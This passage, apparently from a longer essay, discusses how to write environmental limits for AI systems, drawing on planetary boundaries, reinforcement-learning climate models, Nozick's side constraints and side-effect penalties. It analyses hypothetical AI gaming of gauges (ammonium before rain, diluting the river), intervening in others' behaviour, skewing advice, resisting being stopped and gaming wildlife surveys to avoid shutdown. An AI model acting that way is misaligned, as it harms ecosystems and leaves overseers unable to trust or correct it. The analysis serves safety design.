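The region a stock is in depends on what people are willing to do. If the villagers insist on their usual catch of 10 tonnes, a stock of 26 is in an abyss and a stock of 20 is in a trench. If they will accept 7 tonnes for five years, a stock of 20 is in the dark upstream, because it can recover to a level that supports their usual catch without further restraint.

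Cases like the lakes are hard to write AI rules for. In one invented example, two kinds of plant compete for a field, and the owner wants plants to cover at least 65 per cent of it. Under normal harvesting, the less productive plant settles at 52 per cent. The owner can keep it at 79 per cent by halving the harvest, but he has to keep the harvest that low forever. Or he can protect the more productive plant until it takes over, after which it covers 79 per cent even under normal harvesting. But each plant has altered the soil to suit itself, so both are sparse during the changeover, and cover drops below 65 per cent. An AI that may never cross the limit can't use this route, even though it leads to the only state that stays above 65 per cent without further care.

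Heitzig and colleagues treat the planetary boundaries as the outermost of five kinds of limit. The tighter kinds also account for how the system changes over time. The next limit inward surrounds the region where good management can keep the system within its limits forever. For the fish, the outermost limit is 25 tonnes and the next is 27.6 tonnes.

Heitzig and colleagues place the present Earth in the dark and assume, for the sake of argument, that it is upstream. People could then head for a shelter by cutting emissions and restoring nature. They could also try to get back within the climate limit sooner by reflecting sunlight into space, but they would have to keep doing it, and an interruption could bring very rapid warming. The assumption that the Earth is upstream matters a great deal, and nobody has shown it to be true. The paper's examples are deliberately simple, most with only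 two variables. If the Earth turns out to be somewhere worse, Heitzig and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with less ambitious limits.

### Training an agent to stay within limits

*Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) lets a reinforcement learning agent look for a sustainable route in two models that combine the climate with the world economy. The simpler model comes from Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*. Its three variables are the carbon in the air above the pre-industrial level, the world's economic output, and the knowledge people have gained from producing renewable energy. Carbon has to stay below 345 billion tonnes, and output above 40 trillion dollars a year. The model starts at 240 billion tonnes and 70 trillion dollars,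 and by its equations carbon would cross its limit in roughly two decades if nobody acted.

At each step the agent could halve the economy's basic growth rate, make renewable energy cheaper relative to fossil fuels, do both, or do neither. Strnad and colleagues tried two rewards. One gave the agent 1 point for every step within the limits and 0 otherwise. The other gave it more points the further it was from the limits.

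Agents with the distance reward always ended up in a shelter, a world that runs on renewable energy and needs no more management. Agents with the simple reward sometimes did too, but sometimes they settled close to the limits in a fossil-fuelled economy with no renewables. This is a backwater, where someone has to restrain growth forever. The simple reward did not distinguish between these futures, so an engineer who wants an AI to leave people in a shelter has to include that in the rule.

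In successful runs from the present state, the agent had to first slow growth and support renewables together, then switch mainly to supporting renewables before output fell too low. Kittel and colleagues had earlier judged some of these routes impossible. Their analysis divides the possible states into a grid and underestimates the set of states that can reach a target, so it may have missed a narrow route.

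The larger model has seven variables, too many for the grid method. Early in training, the agent did nothing between years 20 and 60, which kept the model within the limits for a while but led to a breach after year 100. It learned to act early only after many more practice runs. With further training it got worse, possibly because its memory had filled up with the quiet later years. The agent did quite well when it could see only some of the variables, but in the larger model measurement errors greatly reduced its success. This is worrying because real measurements of the Earth contain many errors.

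These results don't show what an agent would do beyond a limit, because every practice run started within the limits and ended as soon as the agent crossed one. The runs could start within the limits only because Kittel and colleagues had set the carbon limit at 450 ppm, the framework's high-risk line, rather than at the planetary boundary of 350 ppm. On their conversion, 350 ppm is about 135 billion tonnes, far below the starting point of 240 billion. With that limit, the simple reward would have been 0 whatever the agent did, so the agent would have learned nothing. The agent also crossed limits repeatedly during training, which did no harm because the researchers could reset the model.

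*Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) keeps this design. It uses the same three-variable model, and crossing a limit still ends the run with a reward of 0. It also adds a cost for policy measures, since governments can't change policy for free. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* (2025) proposes simulations with many agents, and warns that tipping points and the long delay between an action and its effect on the climate will make the problem hard. Strnad and colleagues wanted to study the policies their agent found, without letting it make real decisions.

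### Three ways to rewrite the rule

An engineer can keep the ordinary threshold constraint for any variable that is still within its limit, such as ozone. For variables that have already exceeded their limits, she needs a new rule. She could tell the AI not to make the variable worse, to stay within its share of an agreed recovery path, or to bring the variable back within its limit. Suppose the lake holds 20 tonnes of fish and the AI runs one boat, which normally takes a tenth of the catch.

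**Do not make it worse.** The villagers and the AI could meet this rule by catching 8 tonnes a year together, which would keep the stock at 20 forever. They would catch 2 tonnes a year less than usual, so after eight years they would have given up more fish than they would during the five-year recovery. A murky lake with a folded curve could likewise stay murky forever under this rule.

The rule also needs a baseline. If "worse" means worse than today, one farm's AI can't keep the rule for carbon dioxide, because the concentration keeps rising whatever the farm does. If it means worse than without the AI, the AI can always do nothing, but it can do very little else, because every kilogram of fertiliser adds some nitrogen. The AI could try to make up for the nitrogen by planting a wood. *Thinking like a mountain*, an essay on healthcare ethics, argues against such trades, because each planetary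 boundary is a separate condition for a stable Earth and a gain on one can't offset a loss on another. That seems right, but applying the rule strictly to each variable would forbid an AI to clean up sulphate haze, because the haze cools the Earth, and would also forbid the changeover between the two plants.

If the engineer updates the baseline every year, the limit gets looser whenever somebody else does damage. An AI trying to spread more fertiliser would then benefit from its neighbours' pollution. The engineer should fix the baseline once, and use the rule only until people agree on a better one.

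**An agent can stay within a share of a recovery path.** People first decide how fast the variable should recover, then divide up the use allowed each year. If governments agreed to cut annual nitrogen use from 165 to 62 million tonnes in equal steps over 20 years, the total would fall by 5.15 million tonnes each year. A farm that uses 100 tonnes today, and whose share shrinks in proportion, could use 96.9 tonnes next year and 37.6 in the last year. The farm's AI can comply from the first day, whatever its neighbours do.

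The recovery path has to end inside the viability kernel, which may lie beyond the official limit. If the villagers stopped rebuilding the stock at 25 tonnes and went back to catching 10, the stock would collapse again.

The weakness of this rule is that other people may ignore the path. On a path of 7 tonnes a year, the AI's boat is allowed to take 0.7. If the other boats keep taking 9, the stock will shrink until the fish die out, even if the AI keeps to its share or catches nothing.

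The third rule, **bring it back**, makes the AI responsible for the result. It has to choose the plan with the smallest expected excess over the limit, added up over time. This always gives the AI guidance, because some plans lead to less excess than others even when none leads to zero. It also seems to be what people want, because they care about the fish and not about whether the AI is to blame. But the AI can save this stock only by making the other boats catch less, since changing its own catch isn't enough.

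### Nozick's distinction

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described two ways of taking rights seriously. Someone who treats rights as side constraints doesn't violate them, whatever else she is trying to achieve. Someone whose goal is to minimize violations will violate one person's rights if that prevents more violations by others. Nozick imagined a mob, enraged by a crime, that is about to burn down part of a town. A man could calm the mob by having someone he knows to be innocent punished. He would do this if his goal were to minimize violations, but not if he treated rights as side constraints.

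Davidad borrowed the name of his "night watchman" AI from Nozick. His measure of a breach works like a side constraint, because it counts only what the AI itself causes. Requiring the AI to keep to its share of a recovery path is also a side constraint. But telling it to bring the Earth back within the limit gives it a goal, and so a reason to intervene in what other people do.

This matters more when the AI is more powerful. Suppose a company's AI controls activities that produce a thousandth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Under a share, it is finished once it has made its own cuts. Under the goal, nearly everything useful it could do would involve changing other people's behaviour, because they produce the other 99.9 per cent of emissions. It might buy coal mines in order to close them, lobby parliaments or influence what voters read. A weak AI with the same goal would only cut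 its own emissions, because it couldn't do anything else.

Davidad's cap on the AI's score doesn't help much, since carbon dioxide is 76 ppm above its limit and the AI might not bring it back within the limit for generations. Revisions to the limits make the problem worse. The new baseline for ocean acidification in 2025 would by itself have given an AI with this goal a reason to start intervening in shipping, farming and power generation.

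A defender of the goal could reply that Nozick's argument is about people. He held that each person has a separate life, and that nobody may use one person merely as a means of helping others. That reasoning doesn't apply to nitrogen. A tonne that a neighbour keeps out of the river helps the wetland as much as a tonne that the AI keeps out, so it's hard to see why the AI should care only about its own.

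This reply is correct about the wetland, but the AI can keep the neighbour's nitrogen out of the river only by persuading, paying, tricking or forcing him, and some of those would wrong him. Membrane constraints would stop the AI from using force against his body or his home. They wouldn't block everything else, since manipulative advertising was already a weak point in davidad's measure. The better reason for preferring a share is that people can check whether an AI has kept to it, whereas they can't foresee everything a capable AI might do to other people to restore a variable.

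### Leaving recovery to people

If AIs do no more than keep to their own shares, someone else has to bring about the recovery. Governments, courts and fisheries authorities can do this by making laws for the other boats and fining those that break them. They have sometimes succeeded, as with the ozone layer.

The obvious objection is that they are slow. Carbon dioxide has been over its limit for decades and is still rising. Delay also increases the sacrifice needed for recovery, which rose from 3 tonnes to 15 in about seven years in the fish example. If the villagers argue for long enough, it may become impossible to save the stock while an AI that could have stopped the other boats stays in harbour. Anyone who chooses shares over the goal has to accept that some ecosystems will be lost this way.

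Still, the goal doesn't guarantee that they will be saved. An AI that took over the fishery would rely on its own estimate of the stock, and Strnad and colleagues' agent did badly when its measurements contained errors. If the villagers make a mistake, they can change their minds next year, but they might not be able to correct an AI that had taken over, because an AI trying to restore the stock has a reason to resist being stopped.

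An AI can also help without taking charge. It could work out the table of catches and years, tell the villagers that 26 tonnes is already too little, and let them choose between a one-year ban and a five-year cut. Strnad and colleagues meant their agent to be used in much this way. The villagers would need to be able to check the figures, because an adviser with a goal of its own could skew them.

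People should also be the ones who decide when to give up on a limit. Some variables can't be brought back within their limits, and then the limit has to change. But an AI whose goal is to catch more fish has a reason to report that recovery is hopeless, so somebody else should have to confirm it.

An order to bring a system back within its limit can be acceptable for small jobs. A river authority could, for example, tell an AI to raise a marsh to its minimum water level using only two sluice gates. An engineer can work out in advance what opening and closing the gates will do, and if the gates aren't enough, the AI has to report that and wait for instructions.

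## Could an AI keep every limit and still ruin ecosystems?

An AI that controls only two sluice gates can do little for a marsh except let in more river water. Suppose the river authority likes the results and gives the AI pumps, diggers and a budget, but still requires only that the depth gauge read at least 40 centimetres. The AI could meet that requirement by damming the outlet, which would make the water stagnate, or by letting in seawater from the estuary, which would kill the frogs. It could even meet it by digging a pit around the gauge.

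While the AI could change the water's depth only with the gates, depth was a good guide to the health of the marsh, because more depth meant more fresh water. Depth stopped being a good guide when the AI gained other ways to change it. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote more generally that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

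People also keep to limits while harming what the limits are meant to protect. For decades the European Union limited how much fish each country's boats could land, so crews who caught too much threw the surplus overboard, mostly dead. Landings stayed within the quotas, but the boats killed more fish than they landed.

An AI gains by keeping nitrate below the limit of 2 milligrams per litre as cheaply as possible, because every saving means more wheat. It gains nothing by pushing nitrate far below 2, which is why a limit might seem safer than a target. Suppose the reading is 3, and the AI on the upstream farm has four ways to bring it down to 2 (the costs are invented).

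| Method | Wheat given up (tonnes) | Effect on the wetland |
|---|---|---|
| Spread less fertiliser | 200 | Fewer fish die |
| Plant reeds along the river to absorb nitrate | 60 | Fewer fish die |
| Pump clean groundwater into the river above the gauge | 15 | The same nitrogen arrives, and nearby springs may dry up |
| Spread ammonium just before heavy rain instead of nitrate | 5 | More fish may die |

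The last method works because the rain carries the ammonium into the river before soil microbes can turn it into nitrate. The gauge doesn't measure ammonium, some of which becomes ammonia, which poisons fish. If the engineer adds an ammonium gauge, the AI will switch to pumping clean water into the river. If the river carries 1,000 litres a second at 3 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, adding 500 litres of clean water a second lowers the concentration to 2 milligrams per litre, but the wetland still receives 3,000 milligrams of nitrogen every second.

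Better planning can make the problem worse even when the AI isn't exploiting a gap in the rule. Suppose every plan it considers would push the reading to 2.5, but its forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 5 per cent of the plans will seem to keep the river below 2. The chance that at least one plan looks acceptable is 39 per cent if the AI considers 10, and over 99 per cent if it considers 100. If heavy spreading grows more wheat, the AI will then choose a plan because the forecast for it is wrong. It can correct for this only if it knows how large its forecast errors are.

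### Plantations that remove carbon dioxide

The same thing can happen with a planetary boundary. Suppose an AI has to bring carbon dioxide back to 350 ppm and is under no other limit. It could plant fast-growing grass, burn the harvest in power stations, capture the carbon dioxide from the chimneys and store it underground. Engineers call this bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), and many official scenarios for meeting the Paris Agreement rely on it. The AI would have no reason to stop planting at the edge of a forest or a marsh.

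Heck, Gerten and colleagues (2018), in *Biomass-based negative emissions difficult to reconcile with planetary boundaries*, studied how large plantations would affect the other variables. The plantations would ease the pressure on the climate, but would probably bring freshwater use closer to its limit. They would also push land-system change, biosphere integrity and the flows of nitrogen and phosphorus further beyond their limits.

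According to climatechange.ie's *Geoengineering carries ‘large risks’ for the natural world, studies show*, the researchers also found that the plantations could remove at most 60 million tonnes of carbon a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, without adding to the damage. This is the "do not make it worse" rule, applied to the whole Earth. If people accepted more damage but stayed out of the high-risk zone, the estimates started at around 1.2 billion tonnes, 20 times as much.

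The safe figure of 60 million tonnes of carbon, or 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, has held up well. In *Multiple planetary boundaries preclude biomass crops for carbon capture and storage*, Braun, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a newer model and put the figure at about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for land outside today's farms. Scenarios that limit warming to 2 °C assume an average removal of about 7.5 billion tonnes in 2050, often mainly by BECCS (PIK, *Little potential for “climate plantations” within planetary boundaries*, 2025).

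PIK also reports how much each limit would cut the theoretical maximum if it were the only one:

| Limit | Reduction in possible removal |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 21% |
| Fresh water | 59% |
| Forest cover | 61% |
| Biosphere integrity | 93% |

If the four limits acted independently, they would leave

0.79 × 0.41 × 0.39 × 0.07 ≈ 0.9 per cent

of the maximum. Without the limit on biosphere integrity, about 13 per cent would be left. On this rough assumption, an engineer who dropped that limit because it is so hard to measure would allow the AI to plant 14 times as much.

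Simultaneous limits therefore block most of the damage that a single carbon limit would invite, but they don't protect food. Braun and colleagues chose to keep today's farmland for farming, which no planetary boundary required. An AI bound only by the nine boundaries could grow its grass on wheat fields instead. PIK thinks plantations on farmland are feasible only if people change how they eat, for example by eating fewer animal products, but the AI could plant them before that happened.

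The answer also depends on how much risk people accept. PIK's *Carbon removal on climate plantations* reports a sustainability limit of 1.4 to 2.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if people accept a "medium risk" to land and nature. That is at least 14 times what Braun and colleagues found, although the two studies may also differ in which land they allow for plantations.

### Reflecting sunlight

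Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two by putting sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Aircraft could put sulphur there too. Radiative forcing is now 3.1 watts per square metre, so an AI that had to bring it down to the limit of 1 would need to reflect another 2.1 watts per square metre, which is less than 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Carbon dioxide, now at 426 ppm, would keep rising, and the sea would keep getting more acidic.

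Whether reflecting sunlight would count as success depends on the definition of forcing. Down To Earth describes the control variable in the 2026 assessment as "greenhouse gas induced radiative forcing", and Globaïa's interactive page describes it as a tally of the extra heat greenhouse gases trap. On that definition, reflecting sunlight wouldn't lower the value.

The published value of 3.1 watts is too low to fit that definition, though. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report estimated that long-lived greenhouse gases alone caused 3.3 watts of forcing in 2019, and their concentrations have risen since. The published value fits the net total much better. The panel put that total at 2.7 watts for 2019, after subtracting the cooling from haze. So the published value seems to allow the sunlight route, even though the definition's wording would rule it out.

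Dirty air also lowers net forcing, because its haze cools the Earth. IGCC, a yearly climate update by an international group of scientists, attributes the speeding up of human-caused warming since the early 2000s mainly to the fading of this haze. An AI held to a limit on net forcing would therefore have a reason to run coal plants without their sulphur filters. The engineer can prevent this by limiting, and measuring, only the forcing from greenhouse gases.

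If she keeps the net total, the other limits still help. Carbon dioxide and the aragonite saturation of seawater have limits of their own, so no amount of reflected sunlight can bring the Earth back within its safe operating space. None of those limits forbids the AI to try, however. The aerosol limit looks as if it should, but it applies to the difference in optical depth between the hemispheres. If the AI adds 0.1 to both, the difference is

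(N + 0.1) − (S + 0.1) = N − S,

which is still about 0.06, where N and S are the averages for the Northern and Southern Hemispheres. The regional limit for South Asia would register the change if it counts haze in the stratosphere, since the reading there would rise from 0.32 to 0.42. The droplets also speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. But the ozone layer is at 286 Dobson units and its limit is 277, so the AI could destroy 3 per cent of the ozone without crossing it.

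Reflecting sunlight might help coral reefs by cooling the water, but it could harm farms and forests by changing rainfall. People might reasonably decide to do it one day, but none of the nine limits requires an AI to ask them first.

### What the nine limits leave out

The limits prevent an AI from trading one measured variable for another, but they don't cover damage to things nobody measures. For example, Down To Earth reports that the 2026 assessment highlights destructive fishing and future deep-sea mining as threats to the deep seafloor, yet none of the 13 control variables describes the seafloor. The variable for the share of plant growth that people take applies to land, and the one for acidity applies to surface water. An AI could scrape a large area of seabed bare without changing any of the variables, unless a species died out.

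Other damage starts in the economy. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of drones that reduce pesticide use but are too expensive for smallholders, so large farms expand and plant a single crop over wider areas. This reduces the variety of crops and wildlife, a loss that "no environmental metric was designed to detect". She doesn't measure how often this happens, and it may not happen everywhere.

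A global limit can reveal a problem with self-driving cars, another of her examples. Each vehicle emits 21 per cent less energy-related carbon in operation, but people tend to travel more. Once manufacturing and roads are included, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8 per cent more greenhouse gas than ordinary electric cars. An AI that counted only the savings in each car would miss this increase, but the extra emissions would still show up in the world's carbon dioxide. The loss of wildflowers on a merged farm, however, might not show up in any of the 13 variables.

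Damage can also take decades to discover. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safe refrigerants because they didn't burn and weren't poisonous to breathe. Scientists didn't suspect until 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. CFCs would have passed the safety tests of 1930, so the limit on untested chemicals would have allowed them. The 2026 assessment similarly warns that the effects of synthetic chemicals may stay unknown until the damage is widespread.

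On the farm, nitrate that sinks into groundwater can take decades to reach the river. An AI that plans one season at a time has a reason to put its fertiliser on fields that drain into groundwater rather than straight into the river, because the river gauge won't detect the nitrate for 30 years. A longer planning period helps only if the AI's model includes the groundwater. Strnad and colleagues ran the larger of their two models for up to 500 simulated years, because some runs that seemed to have settled crossed a limit much later. If they had stopped at year 100, they would have counted some of those runs as successes.

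### The night watchman

Davidad's "night watchman" of August 2022, which he scored by its worst-off citizen, would be powerful enough to keep the peace by itself. It would give every citizen a basic level of security and do nothing more. One way to write its score is

U = min over i of min(−B_i, −S_i),

where B_i is the breach that citizen i suffers and S_i is her shortfall in natural resources. The best possible score is zero.

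The resource term covers harms that the other two kinds of constraint miss. If an AI turned wheat fields into carbon plantations and people went hungry, U would fall, even though nobody had touched those people and no planetary boundary had been crossed. U would also fall if an AI drained the river that a village drinks from.

Using the minimum can remove the AI's reason to help anyone but the worst-off citizen, though. Suppose a drought leaves one villager with a shortfall of 5 that nobody can relieve. U is then −5 even if the others' shortfalls rise from 0 to 4. The engineer could tell the AI that, when two plans leave the worst-off citizen equally badly off, it should compare the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on until the plans differ. That would restore the AI's reason to help the others.

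The score protects a wetland much less. Davidad said that the citizens might include humans and AIs, but he didn't mention ecosystems. The AI could satisfy the resource term with a water treatment plant and let the fish die. If the engineer counted ecosystems as citizens too, the minimum would become nearly useless. The Aral Sea in Central Asia has lost most of its water to irrigation, and no AI will refill it soon. Its very low score would set U, and every other lake could decline to nearly the same condition before U changed.

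Davidad also accepted that such an AI would need to be able to threaten force, and that people could lose everything if it failed once. An engineer running a farm can use the resource term without adopting the rest.

### A set of limits for each ecosystem

A more direct remedy is to give every ecosystem its own limits:

x_jk ≥ ℓ_jk for every ecosystem j and every variable k,

with the sign reversed for pollutants. The marsh would need a minimum for depth, oxygen and breeding frogs, and a maximum for salt, nitrate and ammonium. Damming the outlet would then break the oxygen limit, and seawater would break the salt limit. Each extra gauge removes some of the cheap ways to satisfy the others.

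But a long list of limits makes the original probability condition almost impossible to meet. With 1,000 ecosystems and five variables each, there are 5,000 limits. If an AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping each one, and the risks were independent, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping them all. To have a 95 per cent chance of keeping them all, it would need about a 99.999 per cent chance of keeping each one, and no ecological forecast is that reliable. The engineer should set a separate accepted risk for each limit, with the smallest risks for places like Devils Hole, where a mistake would be permanent.

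She will also have to leave things out. Counting breeding frogs takes people with torches and several wet nights in spring, and most ponds have no one to do it.

### Penalties for side effects

Some AI researchers have tried to do without a list. They want the AI to leave the world roughly as it would have been if the AI had not acted, even in respects that nobody thought to write down.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. They compare the states that could still follow the AI's action with those that could have followed if it had done nothing, and charge the AI for each loss:

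penalty = average over all states s of max(0, r₀(s) − r(s)).

Here r₀(s) is how easily the AI could reach state s after doing nothing, and r(s) is how easily it can reach s after the action. Permanently draining the marsh would make every state with a healthy marsh unreachable, so the penalty would be large.

Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes how it works. The designer gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. Let Q_i(a) be how well it could do at goal i after taking action a. The AI then maximises

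R(a) − λ × Σ_i |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)| / scale,

where R(a) is the reward for its real task. One choice of scale is the sum of the Q_i for doing nothing. Suppose the AI can't undo the drainage, and the auxiliary goals have these values:

| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After draining the marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the marsh wet | 10 | 0 |
| Grow reeds | 10 | 2 |
| Store grain | 10 | 13 |

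The changes add up to 21, and dividing by 30 gives 0.7. If draining the marsh adds 7 units of harvest, any λ above 10 will stop the AI from draining it. But if the designer had replaced the first two goals with parking tractors and charging batteries, which drainage doesn't affect, the penalty would be 3/30, or 0.1, and λ would have to exceed 70. The designer therefore still has to list what to protect, by choosing goals that depend on it.

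The gain in grain storage also raises the penalty, because this method penalizes improvements as well as losses. That discourages an AI from gathering power, but also from restoring a ruined marsh.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on neural networks that learn to care for others, points out that attainable utility preservation protects only the agent's own options. Relative reachability as written above has the same limitation, since r(s) measures only what the AI itself can reach. An AI that could refill the marsh within a week loses almost no options by leaving it dry for 50 years. If its model of the marsh contains water but no frogs, neither penalty will reflect the frogs' disappearance.

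*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* also puts the limit on harm to others first and lets the AI pursue its own aims within that limit. In earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the AI's task comes first, and the AI reduces side effects only within a set allowance. If the farm's AI may give up at most 5 per cent of its harvest and saving the marsh would mean giving up 8 per cent, the AI won't save the marsh. Putting the limit first is clearly better for an ecosystem that people can't replace.

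An AI trained only to avoid penalties, with no reward for the harvest, might learn to do nothing. It would not pollute the marsh with fertiliser, but it would also leave the sluice gates shut in a drought. *RLVP* (2026) reports that when an agent was trained with a penalty and no reward for its task, success fell to zero in every training run because the agent learned to do nothing useful. The paper's remedy is to reward the outcome as well, give credit for meeting obligations and start training with a few demonstrations of acceptable behaviour.

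None of these results comes from an ecosystem, and researchers have tested side-effect penalties mostly in small artificial worlds. The penalties are worth adding to an AI that also has local limits, but they would be a poor replacement for those limits.

### Earth alignment

Sustainability researchers have approached the problem by starting with the Earth rather than the agent. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025) propose that people should develop and use AI "to promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". They set three criteria. AI should speed up, or at least not obstruct, the shift to sustainable production within the planetary boundaries. Access to AI should be fair, without concentrating power. AI should also strengthen social trust and reliable information, because divided societies struggle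 to make long-term decisions.

The third criterion matters for a marsh because it bears on the manipulative advertising that davidad's membranes fail to block. An AI that persuades voters to abolish the nitrate limit can then spread any amount of nitrate without breaking a rule.

Gaffney and colleagues address governments, companies and investors. They suggest, for example, that governments should class an AI system as high-risk or unacceptable if it could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth. They don't define a quantity that an engineer could put into a machine, and they describe alignment as a spectrum from strong to weak. Their principle is also meant to serve humankind, so it offers little protection to a species that people could do without. Pérez-Ortiz goes further, asking designers to treat the limits of ecosystems as constraints in their own right rather than infer them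 from what happens to people.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests using the indicators from Kate Raworth's "doughnut" to put the Earth alignment principle into practice. It also considers limits on data centres' energy use, budgets for computing power and high environmental taxes. These would restrain the companies that run AI, but a farm AI could ruin a wetland while using very little electricity.

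Nobody seems to have published a formal safety specification for a capable AI that contains the nine planetary boundaries. The closest work uses toy models in which an AI searches for good policies. Strnad and colleagues used one boundary, for carbon. Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, put several agents into the same three-variable model. Agents that worked towards a common goal reached a sustainable future in over 90 per cent of tests, while agents with opposing rewards rarely did. This suggests that rules that restrain one AI at a time may not be enough when several AIs interact.

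Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025), in *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, come closest to a general formula. Let v_n be the margin by which the model meets limit n, averaged over time, and let w_n be its weight. Their score is

D = Σ w_n v_n if the model meets every limit, and

D = Σ w_n min(0, v_n) if it doesn't.

When every limit must be kept, a surplus on one indicator can't make up for a failure on another, which is a property an engineer would want. In one study, an agent learned to reach the acceptable region in a model with one environmental and one social indicator.

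Inside that region, though, the agent can trade one indicator against another. With equal weights, an environmental margin of 0.01 and a social margin of 0.5 give a score of 0.255, while margins of 0.2 on both give 0.2. The agent therefore has a reason to move right up to the environmental limit. Vrizzi and O'Neill acknowledge that a single score isn't strictly consistent with the principle that gains in one place can't offset losses in another. Averaging over time can also let good margins in the early years hide a collapse in the last.

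### The farm again

The engineer upstream of the wetland could combine several of these rules. The table shows how each rule would apply to five things her AI might do to grow more wheat.

| Action | Membrane constraint | Nine planetary boundaries | Limits on the wetland | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray pesticide into a neighbour's lungs | Blocks it | Allow it | Allow it | May allow it |
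| Spread enough nitrate for a reading of 4 | Allows it | Allow it | Block it | May allow it |
| Spread ammonium before rain | Blocks it only if fish are on the list | Allow it | Block it only with an ammonium gauge | May allow it |
| Concrete over a frog pond outside the wetland | Allows it | Allow it | Allow it | Blocks it if an auxiliary goal involves the pond |
| Let nitrate sink into the groundwater | Allows it | Allow it | Allow it until the nitrate arrives | Allows it unless the model includes groundwater |

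The planetary boundaries column is discouraging, but one farm is too small to change a global figure. Giving the farm a share of the global nitrogen limit would cap the total nitrogen it spreads, including what goes into the groundwater, though it would not protect the pond.

Several imperfect rules are better than one, though by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose four rules each block nine out of ten harmful plans, independently of one another. Only one harmful plan in 10,000 gets past all four, but if the AI considers a million harmful plans, about 100 will pass. If those plans grow the most wheat, the AI will choose one. The rules probably won't be independent either. For example, a model that omits groundwater would cause errors in both the wetland limit and the side-effect penalty.

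The engineer can therefore do more by narrowing the AI's options than by adding a fifth rule of the same kind. She could let it choose only from fertilisers, doses and dates that people have tried on similar farms. It would grow somewhat less wheat, but would never discover the ammonium trick. The charge for damage below the limits would also help.

She should also keep some measurements out of the rules. If the villagers count mayflies and frogs each spring, and the AI neither gains nor loses by the results, it has no reason to influence them. A fall in mayflies while every gauge looks normal would then be good evidence that something is wrong with the rules. People should then look for the cause. If they instead made the mayfly count a new limit, the AI might breed mayflies in a tank and release them before the survey.

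This protection weakens as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that expects people to shut it down when the mayflies disappear may work out which species and sites the villagers survey and protect only those, so the villagers should change both from year to year. Even then, no survey of living things can reveal nitrate that is still underground. Detecting it requires a few test wells and someone to keep reading them for 30 years.
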